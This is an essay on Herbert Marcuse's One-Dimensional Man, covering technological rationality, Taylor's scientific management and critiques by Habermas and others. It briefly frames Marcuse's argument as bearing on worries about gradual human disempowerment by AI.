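# Herbert Marcuse on technological rationality as political domination, and what it says about comfortable disempowerment by AI

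## Marcuse, his book and the societies it describes

Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) was a German-American philosopher and a member of the Frankfurt School, a circle of Marxist thinkers who went into exile when the Nazis took power. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that the richest industrial societies governed people mainly through comfort. The system provided so much to so many people that opposing it came to seem foolish, even to those whose lives it controlled. Marcuse thought this was true, with differences, on both sides of the Cold War, and that their rivalry helped sustain it.

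Some people who write about artificial intelligence have recently turned to the book. *The Marcusean Mind* (2024), a collection of essays, includes a chapter by Matthew Lucky on false needs and AI. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) draws on Marcuse to explain how generative AI can impose standard forms on creative work. The book bears most directly on gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose influence over their economy, culture and state as AI gradually replaces them, without a sudden takeover, because Marcuse described a population that had already lost such influence and was mostly content.

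Marcuse's interest in why revolutions fail began with the German revolution of 1918, in which he took part. The army had called him up as a teenager during the First World War, and he spent his service tending horses in Berlin. When the empire collapsed, soldiers and workers set up elected councils, and the soldiers of one Berlin council voted Marcuse into its leadership. His hopes did not last. The sociologist Craig Calhoun recounts in his *Foreword* to *The Marcusean Mind* that most of the soldiers wanted stability more than a new society, and many voted for their old officers.

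In 1928 Marcuse went to Freiburg to study under Martin Heidegger, who had just published *Being and Time*. Heidegger objected to the habit of treating the world as a stock of things to use, an objection that recurs in Marcuse's later writing on technology. But Heidegger described the conditions of human existence in general, while Marcuse wanted to know who oppressed whom, and how. The two parted in 1932 as Heidegger moved toward Nazism. With no prospect of a German professorship, Marcuse joined the Institute for Social Research, the Frankfurt School's home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*, he never worked in Frankfurt. The Institute had already moved its endowment to Holland and opened an office in Geneva, and by July 1934 Marcuse was at its branch at Columbia University in New York.

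In 1942, a year after publishing an essay that set out the idea of technological rationality, Marcuse went to Washington. He worked first for the Office of War Information and then for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, and he stayed in government service until the early 1950s. In *A Marcuse Renaissance?*, Douglas Kellner (1994) describes thirty-three theses on the state of the world that Marcuse wrote in 1947 for the relaunch of a journal, which never happened. Marcuse already argued there, as he later did in *One-Dimensional Man*, that capitalism had stabilised, that it was drawing the working class in, and that the Western and Soviet camps were both hostile to any real socialism. Kellner reads the theses as a forecast of the book, which they are on these points, but in another respect they are nearly its opposite. In 1947 Marcuse expected the states whose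 old ruling class had survived the war to turn fascist before long, and he feared a war between the blocs. Neither had happened by 1964, when the book was published. By then he had to explain a West that kept its elections and newspapers, grew steadily richer, and still seemed to him unfree.

He later taught at Brandeis University and then at the University of California, San Diego. The paperback came out in 1966. That same year, Students for a Democratic Society, an organisation of the American New Left, put the book on its political education curriculum, according to Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong* (2021). It was an odd choice for so bleak a book. People called Marcuse the guru of the New Left, a title he refused.

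### The revolution that did not come

Marcuse was a Marxist, and his book starts from a prediction of Marx's that had failed. In Marx's theory, as Marcuse sets it out, poverty, more than persuasion, would lead industrial workers to overthrow capitalism. Their labour produced the necessities and luxuries of life while they lived in filth and poverty. They would realise that they could not go on living like that, and changing society would become "a matter of life and death". The need for revolution would therefore exist among the workers before the revolution came. Once they had won, they would destroy capitalism's political machinery but keep its technology and run it to meet people's needs.

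The prediction had been failing for decades. Several attempts at revolution in Europe failed. The Russian revolution of 1917 succeeded, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was not led by industrial workers and ended in a new form of totalitarianism. Capitalism survived the Great Depression, and German workers did not stop the Nazis. In exile, the Institute spent much of its effort studying these failures and trying to find out what made people submit to authority.

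In all those cases, though, the workers were badly off. By 1960 the puzzle had changed, because workers in the United States and Western Europe had cars and television sets, and some had pensions. One of Marcuse's examples, taken from the sociologist Serge Mallet, is a Caltex oil refinery at Ambès in France. Its workers could count on the firm for support in illness, disability and old age, and their unions would put off wage demands when the company needed money for investment. People in that position may have plenty of complaints, but they are not convinced that life under the present system has become impossible, and Marx's theory depended on that conviction.

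Marcuse rejects two Marxist explanations for this, and the rest of his book depends on his rejecting them. Some Marxists attributed it entirely to a change in the workers' minds. Marcuse finds this strangely inconsistent, because so large a change in how workers thought must have involved a change in how they lived. He looks for that change in the work itself as well as in what wages could buy. Other Marxists stretched the word "impoverishment" to cover a suburban home with a car and a television. Marcuse rejects this in a footnote, arguing that impoverishment has to mean conditions so intolerable that people need to overturn them, since every revolution against a society's basic institutions has begun from such a need.

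Marcuse grants the central fact against Marx, that workers in the most advanced countries no longer looked like a revolutionary class. He still argues that a society that lives on the brink of nuclear war and preserves misery amid unprecedented wealth needs to change, even though most of its members accept it. He says this change is needed "by the society as a whole, for every one of its members", which is a large claim to make on behalf of people who do not make it themselves. He concedes that with no group to act on it, the theory falls back to "a high level of abstraction", and commitment to radical change starts to look like a matter of personal preference.

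Other Marxists thought he had conceded too much. Paul Mattick, whose critical review Calhoun suggests was the one Marcuse appreciated most, doubted that consumer capitalism had won over the working class or outgrown its crises. Gonzalez (2018) goes further and reads the book as rejecting class struggle altogether, which seems too strong. Marcuse no longer expected the workers to act, but he still calls the bourgeoisie and the proletariat the basic classes of the capitalist world, and still holds that capitalist production depends on extracting surplus value from labour.

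Mattick's doubt is harder to answer because it concerns facts, and the book gives few of them. Marcuse admits that he has "rarely given specific references". For the attitudes of workers he relies on studies of particular plants, like the one at Ambès. For the rest he refers the reader to the sociologist C. Wright Mills and to popular books such as Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, and suggests that the most telling evidence may come from watching television or listening to AM radio for an hour on a couple of days, commercials included. Those broadcasts would not show what the audience wanted, or what they would have put up with losing.

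### The terms of the argument

Marcuse writes in the vocabulary of Hegel and Marx, and some of his words mean more than they do in everyday use. The *apparatus* is all of a society's machines, firms, offices and procedures for producing and distributing goods, including the payroll department as well as the assembly line. The single word fits his view that these parts work as one system, which determines in advance what gets made, which skills people need and, increasingly, what they want.

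*Domination* is a condition in which powers that people do not control set both their aims and the means of pursuing them. It requires no tyrant or cruelty. A well-paid worker with a vote and a pleasant house is dominated if he or she has no say in the decisions "over life and death, over personal and national security". Managers are dominated too, since they increasingly depend on the machinery they administer. Showing that people are comfortable therefore does not refute the charge of domination.

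The definition is also so wide that it covers almost everyone in any large society to some degree, so Marcuse needs a way to distinguish avoidable domination from necessity. His test compares what a society does with what it could do using the resources it already has. If it could meet everyone's needs with much less toil, and does not, then the toil that remains is open to criticism. He accepts that this test rests on two value judgments. The first is that human life can and ought to be made worth living. The second is that a given society has specific means of improving it, and he thinks this must be established by looking at the facts.

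*Qualitative change* is change to different institutions and ways of living, rather than more or better of the same. Higher wages do not count. Marcuse also excludes nationalising some industries and giving labour a larger part in management, as long as labour goes on supporting the system. He is much less definite about what would count, and says that one can describe it only by what it would end. Economic freedom, for instance, would mean freedom from having to earn a living.

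A *negation* is a force or an idea that contradicts what exists. Marcuse's phrase "the power of negative thinking" refers roughly to the ability to see that a present arrangement has a history and could be otherwise, though Calhoun remarks that English-speaking readers tend to hear gloom or even nihilism in the phrase. People can also be negations. Marcuse called Marx's worker, who made the wealth and lived in squalor, "the living denial of his society".

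Marcuse calls a society *one-dimensional* when its members can no longer conceive of an alternative to what exists, or act for one. He also applies the term to ways of thinking. It assumes two dimensions, what is and what could be instead, with thought moving between them. Without the second, people can still disagree about taxes or which party should govern, but they disagree only over "alternative policies within the status quo".

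### The plan of the book and its two hypotheses

*One-Dimensional Man* has an introduction and ten chapters in three parts. The first, "One-Dimensional Society", fills nearly half of the Beacon Press edition and contains most of the political argument, with chapters on needs and social control, politics and the Cold War, culture and sexuality, and public language. The second, "One-Dimensional Thought", is a history of reason from Plato and Aristotle to the philosophy of Marcuse's own day, in which a logic of domination gradually becomes prevalent. In the third, "The Chance of the Alternatives", Marcuse asks what a different use of technology would be like and who, if anyone, might bring it about.

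Marcuse uses "advanced industrial society" to mean above all the United States, though he also draws on Britain, West Germany, France and Italy. The Soviet Union is a second case, at an earlier stage of industrialisation, with total nationalisation and a dictatorship. He says that he is projecting tendencies from the most developed societies, and that these do not prevail, or do not yet, in large areas inside and outside those societies. The poor are the obvious exception at home. Comfort has little to do with their obedience, and Marcuse writes that brutality keeps them in line.

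In the introduction, he also warns that he will "vacillate throughout between two contradictory hypotheses". The first is that "advanced industrial society is capable of containing qualitative change for the foreseeable future". The second is that "forces and tendencies exist which may break this containment and explode the society". He does not think a clear answer is possible.

Taken literally, the two hypotheses do not contradict each other. A sea wall may be high enough for any storm that anyone foresees, and there may still be storms that would breach it. The more serious problem is that Marcuse finds both tendencies in the same facts, "even the one in the other". This puts his argument at some risk of fitting whatever happens, since quiet would confirm the first hypothesis and unrest the second. He partly reduces this risk by judging which outcome is more likely, and that judgement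 can be checked against the record. He says that the first tendency is dominant and that the conditions that might reverse it are serving to prevent a reversal. An accident might alter the situation, he says, but even a catastrophe will not unless people recognise what is going on and act differently.

Marcuse makes his best case for the second hypothesis in the last few pages, where he turns to people outside the comfortable majority, such as the unemployed and the "exploited and persecuted of other races". He has in mind the civil rights demonstrators who went into the streets unarmed, knowing they faced dogs, bombs and jail. He thinks their refusal to play by the rules may mark "the beginning of the end of a period". But he adds that nothing indicates a good end, since rich societies can afford concessions and have armies for emergencies. He calls an alliance between these outsiders and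 the most advanced critical thought "nothing but a chance".

Jacobin advises socialists to keep the book's spirit of protest but not its despair about change. Calhoun reads it a little differently, arguing that Marcuse nearly always exaggerated how closed society was while insisting that people could still reach beyond it. Marcuse's wording gives Calhoun some support. Even in his most sweeping passages, Marcuse hedges with verbs that are easy to miss, writing that society "seems to be capable of containing social change" and that refusing to conform "appears to be socially useless".

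## Technological rationality: what the term means

Technological rationality is a way of thinking that judges actions and ideas by how efficiently they serve the existing productive system. In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) says it developed from an older and much more rebellious idea of reason.

### Two kinds of reason

Marcuse says technological rationality developed from an earlier form, which he calls individualistic rationality. Its defenders in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries believed that people could work out for themselves how best to live, and that no outside authority should overrule them. They thought people should follow their self-interest, but only the self-interest they would recognise after questioning everything their society had taught them to want. Marcuse illustrates the idea with Milton's image of Truth as a body that deceivers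 have hacked to pieces, whose friends search for the pieces but will not find them all before the Second Coming.

This idea suits people who run their own affairs. Marcuse thinks free competition supported it, because what people made and sold was recognisably their own doing. Mechanisation then removed that support. The firms with the best machinery won and took control of the weaker ones, and most people were left carrying out tasks that somebody else had designed. An efficient worker still has to think, but is free only to choose "the most adequate means for reaching a goal which he did not set".

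That phrase contains most of the concept. Suppose a company wants its parcels delivered a tenth faster and gives the problem to a warehouse manager. She may be very inventive, redesigning the shelves, rewriting the rota and arguing with her superiors over every detail. She is unlikely to ask whether anyone needs the parcels by tomorrow, and if she did, her colleagues would think she had missed the point. Marcuse is interested in that reaction at least as much as in the order from above. By then everyone in the room judges what is sensible to say by what the apparatus needs.

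Marcuse uses the term "critical rationality" for what survives of the older kind of reason. People who use it accuse a society of failing its own professed principles, such as liberty. He does not think critical and technological rationality are complete opposites, since many truths of one carry over into the other, and an idea that begins in one can become part of the other. For example, the claim that everyone has inalienable rights began as criticism, but its interpreters have often turned it into a defence of efficiency and concentrated power.

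Marcuse's historical account is doubtful. He writes that most of the population gradually lost "the former freedom of the economic subject", which implies that most people once had it. Servants, farm labourers and most women in Milton's England did not. The contrast is more convincing as a description of two ways of judging, either of which people might use in any century.

Marcuse relies on the American economist Thorstein Veblen to explain how a habit learned at the machine reaches people who never touch one. Veblen thought that machine work trained people to see the world as a set of measurable facts and adjust to it, and that timetables and standardised goods extended this training to everybody else. Marcuse says earlier thinkers also respected facts, but they accepted the facts of nature in order to master them and looked at the facts of society in order to change them, while the new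 realist looks at the machine process in order to fit in. Veblen was less sure that the training worked. He thought it ran against human nature and cited the growing custom of taking vacations as evidence, which Marcuse leaves out although he quotes from the same discussion.

### The motorist

Marcuse's main example of fitting in is a man driving to a distant place, who plans his route from highway maps that show towns, lakes and mountains as obstacles to get around. Road signs tell him what to do, and some direct his attention to the scenery or a historic site. Someone has built a parking space where the view is best, and billboards suggest when to stop for a drink. Marcuse shows little contempt for any of this. He writes that others have done the man's thinking for him, "and perhaps for the better", and that the arrangements are for the man's safety and comfort and "he receives what he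 wants".

A motorist who refused to follow the directions could steer by the sun, or drive past the viewpoint and stop somewhere with no view. He would arrive late or not at all, and his only gain would be having made the decisions himself. Marcuse says such a person would become a "crank", and that following the directions is "not only perfectly rational but also perfectly reasonable". Someone who obeys out of fear knows that another person is restricting him, but the motorist has nobody to resent. If he gives up some freedom, he does so because he has compared the options and compliance is the better one.

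The example supports Marcuse's point less well than he wants, though, because the man chose where to go. He gave up only the choice of means, which is nearly the reverse of the case of the worker who chooses the means to someone else's goal. A defender of Marcuse could reply that the means also shape smaller ends, since the signs influence what the man thinks worth seeing and the map influences which destinations occur to him, but a driver can ignore most of that influence.

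Marcuse also generalizes too quickly from this driver when he concludes that "all protest is senseless". Residents who oppose a new highway's route at a public meeting are not cranks, and they may win. The driver looks foolish because he refuses alone and can refuse only his own share of the convenience.

### Taylor's code of laws

In a factory, the goal clearly belongs to someone other than the worker. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, developed what he called scientific management in the late nineteenth century. He or an assistant would break a job into separate motions, time them with a watch and calculate how fast a worker ought to do the whole job. According to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor*, he believed that industry would reach its full potential only if workers obeyed the laws of work that these studies revealed and gave up all claim to discretion. Marcuse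 quotes Taylor on what should happen when a worker objects. Management handles the protest, but a "great code of laws" that binds both sides settles it, rather than either side's opinion. Taylor thought this was more democratic than anything industry had had before, but Marcuse calls it "streamlined autocracy".

One of these laws came from a study at the Bethlehem Steel Company in 1899, which the labour historian Henry Snow describes in *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*. Two of Taylor's assistants had ten fast workers load pig iron as quickly as they could, at a pace that would have come to more than seventy-five tons per man over a full day. Nobody could keep that up, so the assistants took off 40 per cent for rest. This gave about forty-five tons, four times what the loaders had been averaging.

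Snow points out that the 40 per cent was arbitrary. It was also the figure a loader would most want to dispute. An observer with a watch can measure how much iron a man shifts in an hour, but that doesn't settle how tired he should be when he goes home, or for what pay. Taylor defined a fair day's work as the most a worker could do without long-term physical harm, and a worker might reasonably want a different definition.

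In April 1914 Taylor defended his system before a federal commission that Congress had approved after a run of violent labour disputes. As Snow tells it, the commission's lawyer, William Thompson, got Taylor to admit that the owner chose the system and that the workers could not choose the investigator who timed the work. Thompson then suggested that Taylor and his colleagues had the final say on whether a worker's objection was sound. Taylor denied this and said that the code of laws decided. Thompson replied that a code of laws "is an inanimate thing and cannot decide anything". Taylor insisted that he and his associates had not even drawn up the code.

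Thompson's remark is close to the centre of Marcuse's criticism. Workers can ask a manager the reasons for a pace and hope to change the manager's mind. But if the manager presents the pace as something like a law of nature, a worker who keeps objecting seems only to have misunderstood it. Taylor's associate Carl Barth went further, telling the same commission that "there are very few men who have a right to their opinion".

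Edwin Locke (1982) defends Taylor by arguing that before him managers had no objective method for deciding how fast a job should go, and most relied on past experience. This is a fair point, since a foreman's guess could be as arbitrary as the 40 per cent and harder to check. But it only defends measuring, so Marcuse can accept it and still object to managers who use a measurement to end debate on a question that it does not settle.

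The workers are a bigger difficulty for Marcuse. He writes that people surrender their freedom to "the dictum of reason itself" and do not experience the loss as the work of a hostile force, but the workers at Bethlehem seem to have recognized one. Snow describes a gang of Hungarian loaders who saw at once what the new piece rates were for and refused to work under them. Taylor's assistants had them fired, and the gang pressed other loaders not to comply. Seven men eventually agreed to try, but only five came on the first day and three on the second, and just one carried on. Snow concludes that turning workers into machines was "an ambition more than a reality". The case is good evidence of technological rationality among managers and of how they argued with everyone else, but poor evidence that the workers came to think the same way.

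### Why employers comply too

Employers were not free to ignore efficiency either. Marcuse takes the reason from Veblen, who wrote that any technological advantage one competitor gains "becomes a necessity to all the rest, on pain of defeat".

When one firm installs a machine that lowers its costs, it can undercut its rivals, so they have to install the machine too or lose their customers. Once they all have it, no firm is ahead, but none can go back without being undercut. One of Veblen's examples was the typewriter. It made letters quicker to write, so firms wrote more of them, and before long a firm without a typewriter lost the confidence of its correspondents. Veblen thought the typewriter had more than doubled the correspondence needed to do a given amount of business. He saw the same pattern in armaments, and Marcuse's later account of the Cold War depends on a very similar one.

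The competitive argument makes it harder to say who is in charge. A manager who buys the machine to keep up with other firms is also choosing the best means to a goal he did not set. The motorist complied because it was pleasant, whereas the manager has good reason to comply even if he wishes nobody had invented the machine. He may be right that every firm would be better off without it, but it would not make sense for him to give it up alone. The firms would have to give it up together, through an agreement or a law that bound them all.

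### Machines, Weber, Horkheimer and Ellul

Technological rationality is easily confused with several other ideas, most obviously technology itself. Marcuse calls machinery "technics". In 1941 he thought technics could serve freedom as well as oppression, a view he later gave up. He cited Nazi Germany as an example of an efficient economy used for terror. He also thought mechanisation could greatly cut the time people spent earning a living, and he criticised campaigns for the simple life for teaching people to distrust what might free them. Technological rationality can govern work that involves hardly any technology. In Taylor's pig iron example, it governed every minute of the job, though the men carried the iron by hand.

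The German sociologist Max Weber called conduct formally rational to the extent that it relied on exact calculation and general rules, whatever end it served. Marcuse drew on Weber for the connection between mass democracy and bureaucracy, but his concept of technological rationality is narrower than formal rationality. A union treasurer who works out to the penny how many weeks the members can afford to strike is being formally rational. The calculation is not technological rationality, because the members are striking to stop the apparatus. If the officers begin to avoid strikes because strikes are bad for the accounts, their reasoning becomes technological rationality. Marcuse thought the European labour movement had changed in roughly this way as its organisations grew.

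Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research, criticised instrumental reason, meaning reasoning that can be used to find the means to an end but not to judge whether the end is worth having. A burglar who watches a street for a week to learn which house is empty is using instrumental reason well. But the goal is the burglar's own and does not serve the productive system.

Horkheimer's idea also goes back much further than the machine age. In passages from *Eclipse of Reason* quoted in The Charnel-House's *Preliminary Notes and Quotes for a Post on Marxism and Technology* (2011), he describes an ancient division between commanding and planning, seen as pure intellect, and manual work, left to slaves. He also rejects the view that science is destructive "only when perverted", which is harsher than anything Marcuse said about technics in 1941. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*,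 by the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), has an epigraph from Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno in which thought imitates the machine "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine". Their sentence is about what happens to thinking, while Marcuse's concept also concerns whose goals the thinking serves, which would remain an open question whether a person or a machine did it.

The French social theorist Jacques Ellul used *technique* to mean the whole body of efficient methods in every area of life, and believed that it grew by its own momentum, regardless of who owned the factories. Some critics of AI have taken up the idea. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025), on AI scribes in healthcare, discusses Ellul alongside the historian Lewis Mumford, whose work Marcuse also used. *Normativity and Productivism* (2026), on AI sign-language translation, draws on Ellul to argue that adapting a language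 to suit a machine reduces it to a string of isolated gestures.

Marcuse's and Ellul's accounts differ when a company shelves an invention because it would hurt sales. For Ellul, the company has rejected the more efficient method, which should not happen if technique has its own momentum. Marcuse mentions such cases himself, and they fit his account because by "efficient" he means efficient for the apparatus, and the apparatus he describes runs on profit. The cases do limit the competitive argument, since a firm can safely shelve an invention only if its rivals cannot get it.

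### Satellite navigation and a benefits office

A driver using satellite navigation is like Marcuse's motorist but has even less to do. She types in an address and follows the directions, which is usually the sensible choice. She may never learn her way around the city, but she has delegated a task without being dominated, because she chooses the destination and can leave the route without penalty, and the software will work out another. Residents of a quiet street may have more to complain about if the quickest route now takes a thousand drivers past their homes, because they never agreed to it.

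If the same device is used in a delivery van and the employer logs every departure from the route, the situation is different even though the software is the same. The driver is now working toward the firm's goal, and if he knows a better street, he has to justify taking it by the firm's measure of time. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* cites a related argument that digital labour platforms reduce complex skills to a set of numbers and leave workers more dependent on the technology.

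An imaginary benefits office scores all claimants from 0 to 100 on how much help they need, and pays only those who score 65 or more. A man with a bad back gets 61. He says he cannot work. The clerk, who is kind and busy, checks the figures, finds no mistake and tells him that the decision depends only on the score.

Taylor gave Thompson the same answer. Somebody chose 65 as the cutoff. A higher cutoff would turn away more people who need help, and a lower one would pay more people who do not. Somebody also decided how much weight to give pain. People disagree about these choices, and better data on claimants will not settle which mistake is worse. But the man at the counter sees only a number, and if he keeps objecting, he seems to be disputing a calculation.

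The clerk is thinking in the way Marcuse describes. Whether the office dominates the claimant depends on who controls the score. The claimant cannot take his claim to a competitor, so he will have to arrange his life around whatever raises his score. If he and the other claimants have no effective way to change what the score counts or where the cutoff falls, the office dominates them, because a power they do not control is setting their aims.

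A right of appeal does not help much if the tribunal can check only the clerk's arithmetic. The US Commission on Industrial Relations, which questioned Taylor, harshly criticized employers who boasted of hearing grievances while they alone decided the outcome. Its report observed that every tyrant in history had held audiences, and that without collective action by employees there could be "at best only a benevolent despotism". Generous payments would not change this. The report describes the unusually good material conditions at Lead, South Dakota, as what the company gave in return for its workers' absolute submission. A more accurate score would still leave control where it was, though it would be a real improvement and perhaps fairer than the mood of a clerk, who could dominate people without any numbers.

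In 1941, Marcuse thought a public bureaucracy could protect people from private power if it was under democratic control. Suppose a legislature has debated the threshold, the office publishes its method, and claimants' representatives can force it to change that method. The man might still score 61 and get no money, and he might have good grounds for calling that unjust, but it would be much harder to call it domination. Someone could still argue that it was, because claimants are usually a minority, and most of the voters who control the office may never expect to make a claim themselves.

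## How technological rationality becomes political domination

The imaginary benefits office dominates its claimants only if they have no say over the score. Marcuse makes a much broader claim about the societies he describes. He argues that people there have come to reason about politics in the way they reason about machines, and that this habit protects existing arrangements from dispute. He never sets the argument out in order, and spreads it over the introduction, the first two chapters and chapter 6 of *One-Dimensional Man*. Its parts fit together roughly like this:

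1. The apparatus settles people's jobs, skills and, increasingly, wants in advance.
2. Modern science approaches nature as material for control, and a society that lives by this science comes to approach people in the same way.
3. Rule by particular persons gives way to administration, which seems to follow from the facts, so that nobody appears responsible for it.
4. Because the apparatus keeps raising the standard of living, people take whatever raises output to be reasonable, and opposition looks unreasonable.

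Marcuse concludes from this that "technological rationality has become political rationality". People judge a government or a policy by whether it works for the existing apparatus.

### Jobs, skills and wants

The claim about jobs and wants is, by itself, true of every society. A child in a fishing village learns to mend nets and probably grows up wanting a boat, and nobody would call that domination. Marcuse distinguishes the industrial case by an earlier choice. The way a society organises its members' lives, he writes, "involves an initial choice between historical alternatives", and dominant interests settle that choice. He calls the chosen course a "project", in Jean-Paul Sartre's sense, to stress that people were free to choose otherwise. Once a project has entered a society's basic institutions, it tends to shut out the alternatives.

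Suppose a city tears up its tram lines and builds motorways. Thirty years later the shops have moved to the outskirts, and a family without a car has trouble buying food. The family really does need a car, and no advertiser has deceived it. But the need comes from a decision the family had no part in, and the city could now reverse that decision only at enormous cost.

The example supports Marcuse on skills and practical needs, but he also says that the apparatus determines people's "aspirations", and the motorway does not explain those. The family may use it and still wish for trams. The phrase "initial choice" also oversimplifies, since the city probably got its motorways through dozens of separate votes and contracts, and hardly anyone involved thought they were choosing a way of life. Historians would have to establish in each case whose interests prevailed and whether those interests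 had much to do with technology. Paul Mattick thought that profit drove the system.

### How values became preferences

Chapter 6 begins with the history of science. Before modern science, educated Europeans mostly followed Aristotle in thinking that natural things have purposes, which philosophers call final causes. An acorn grows in order to become an oak. Anyone who knows this also knows something about what is good for an acorn, so a description of the world already contains some judgments of better and worse. Galileo and his successors made much more progress by leaving purposes out. They described a falling stone by distance and time, without asking what purpose its fall served.

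Marcuse thinks this success also did harm, because describing nature in quantities "separated the true from the good, science from ethics". What scientists could measure came to count as real. Justice and peace, which they could not measure, survived as "values" that people hold dear but cannot verify. A factory manager may sincerely believe in human dignity and still speed up the production line to fill orders, because the manager treats the orders as facts and dignity as only an ideal. Marcuse adds that such ideals even help to hold a society together, since people can honour them without disrupting it.

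Marcuse calls the attitude behind this science the "technological a priori". Something is a priori if people bring it to experience instead of learning it from experience. On his account, scientists expect, before any particular experiment, that nature will be something they can predict and handle. He draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who traced geometry back to land surveying. Husserl thought that physicists had kept the surveyor's practical interest but forgotten where it came from, and that anyone who has a formula has the foresight that practical life requires. If so, even a physicist with no application in mind works in a way that suits application.

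Marcuse says the technological a priori is also "a political a priori", because transforming nature necessarily transforms the people who do the work and live among the results. He sees a parallel in the history of labour. Scientists reduced matter to its measurable qualities, and in his view society did much the same to workers when it related them to one another as quantities of labour time. A serf owed service to a particular lord, whereas a wage worker sells hours that an employer can add to anybody else's.

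This is also why Marcuse distrusts the neutrality of science, which most people would cite in its defence. He agrees that scientific reason "does not stipulate any practical ends", so people can bend it to almost any end, and those ends will come from existing society. Suppose a consulting engineer answers every question about how to do something but none about whether to do it. She takes no side, but the clients who can afford her already run things, and she never objects to their plans. If everyone else also believes that only an engineer's kind of answer counts as knowledge, those clients will hear few objections from anyone.

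The engineer's critics can also hire her. A miners' union, for example, can pay a doctor to measure the dust in its members' lungs. In chapter 9, Marcuse himself proposes using calculations to criticise existing society. He says one could calculate the least labour a society would need to meet everyone's vital needs, and how far it could reduce anxiety by caring for the sick and the old. The people with the most money to spend on neutral science benefit most from it, which is a serious advantage, but Marcuse's criticism goes further than this.

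The claim that science cannot establish values also does not imply that values are mere preferences. To draw that conclusion, a person must believe that only science yields knowledge. Some philosophers have believed this, and Marcuse attacks some of his contemporaries in the next chapter, but a physicist can do physics without believing it.

The step from nature to people is weaker still. Marcuse himself asks whether the connection between measuring nature and measuring workers is "simply the work of sociological hindsight", then says that he is not concerned with how the two were historically related at the start of the modern period. Without that history, he has only a resemblance between two kinds of counting. Belief in natural purposes did not prevent domination either. Aristotle, who held that belief, thought that some people were slaves by nature. Marcuse knows this and says that domination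 links the older kind of reason with the newer one. But if people dominated each other just as thoroughly when they believed that nature had purposes, losing the belief cannot be what made domination possible, though it may have changed how rulers justified themselves.

### A computer for either side

Marx expected workers to take over the factories and run them for their own benefit, which they can do if the machines are neutral. But if domination is part of how the machines work, it will continue under the new owners.

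Kidd, in *Technology and Nature*, reads Marcuse as arguing in his 1941 essay that tools are ethically neutral and that the politics lies in the social forces that deploy them. By 1964 Marcuse had changed his mind. He wrote that technology "cannot be isolated from the use to which it is put" and that domination is at work "already in the concept and construction of techniques".

Yet in chapter 6 Marcuse also writes that an electronic computer "can serve equally a capitalist or socialist administration", and that a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, can serve a war party or a peace party. He grants that "one may still insist" on this and does not refute it. He then turns from single machines to machinery in general, which he argues "circumscribes an entire culture" once it becomes the universal form of production.

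The concession may weaken his argument less than it seems to, because both of the computer's users in his example are administrations. A machine can work equally well for a ministry and a corporation and still be far more useful to whoever keeps the files than to the people described in them. Marcuse comes close to this point in chapter 9, when he warns against expecting liberation merely from transferring technological power to a new state and a central plan.

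In the same chapter he insists on keeping the machinery, because only machines have made it possible to satisfy needs with less toil. A freer society would depend on "the continued existence of the technical base itself", but it would have to rebuild that base for different ends, which would shape how machines are built as well as how they are used. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, whose mentor was Marcuse, argues that Marcuse wants the strongest possible critique of technology without accepting its "Luddite" consequences. Feenberg finds two theories in Marcuse's work. In one, which comes from Marx, capitalism has adapted technology to its own needs, and everyone could benefit once technology was free of capitalism. In the other, which is closer to Heidegger and Ellul, technical reason serves domination by its nature.

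Feenberg also reports an objection from Joachim Bergmann that is hard to answer. Marcuse says that capitalism holds back technology's power to free people. But to know how much it holds back, we have to know what the technology could do apart from its present uses, and that means treating it as neutral. Suppose Marcuse claimed that a country could feed and house everyone on twenty hours of work a week. He would have to base that figure on what existing machines and methods can produce, yet he has said that domination is built into them. He could reply that some technical knowledge is neutral, such as how much steel a furnace can melt, and that the bias enters when people design a steelworks around the furnace. That reply is sensible, but it gives up much of what he says about science in chapter 6.

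### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher of the Frankfurt School, criticized Marcuse's position in the essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968). In his work on Max Weber, which included the talk *Industrialisierung und Kapitalismus* at a 1964 conference on Weber in Heidelberg, Marcuse had called technology a "historical-social project" that reflects what a society's ruling interests intend to do with people and things. Habermas answered that if technology is a project at all, it is a project "of the human species as a whole".

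Habermas's argument starts from the human body, as Oraldi (2023) shows in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*. A hammer strengthens the arm, eyeglasses improve the eye, and a washing machine takes over a job from the hands. Habermas took from the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen the idea that people have gradually handed one bodily function after another to tools. In doing so, they engage in what Habermas calls *work*. They choose a means to a goal, see whether it succeeds, and correct it if it does not. He contrasts work with *interaction*, in which people try to reach an understanding and treat each other as more than means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he tied both to enduring interests of the human species. Class makes no difference at this level, since a peasant and a capitalist both need the hammer to hit the nail.

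If Habermas is right, Marcuse's new science would not be science. People can stop treating one another as mere means because they can talk to one another. An engineer who wants to bridge a river cannot talk to it and has to find out what will stand up. Habermas could accept a design that did less damage to the river, as Feenberg points out in *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996), but he would regard it as the same technology applied with different goals, rather than the product of a different science.

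Marcuse had already discussed a similar view in chapter 6, that of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who derived logic and mathematics from the general coordination of human action, and ultimately from inherited biological structures. Marcuse replied that he saw no reason why coordinating actions should be mathematical by nature. This is a fair objection to Piaget, but it does not weaken Habermas's argument, which requires only the weaker claim that all technical action aims at success.

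Habermas's objection is strongest against Marcuse's boldest statement, that in a peaceful world science would "establish essentially different facts". Marcuse gives no example of such a fact. He may mean that scientists would ask different questions and so make different discoveries. That is plausible, but they would still be using the science we have. He also admits that readers are justified in suspecting him of wanting to revive a physics of purposes, and can "only assert" that he does not. Feenberg, who mostly agrees with him, thinks the hope for a metaphysically inspired new science discredits the whole approach. The sociologist Ben Agger defends Marcuse by arguing that he is closer to Marx and that Habermas's position implies mere reformism, but both points could be true even if Marcuse is mistaken about science.

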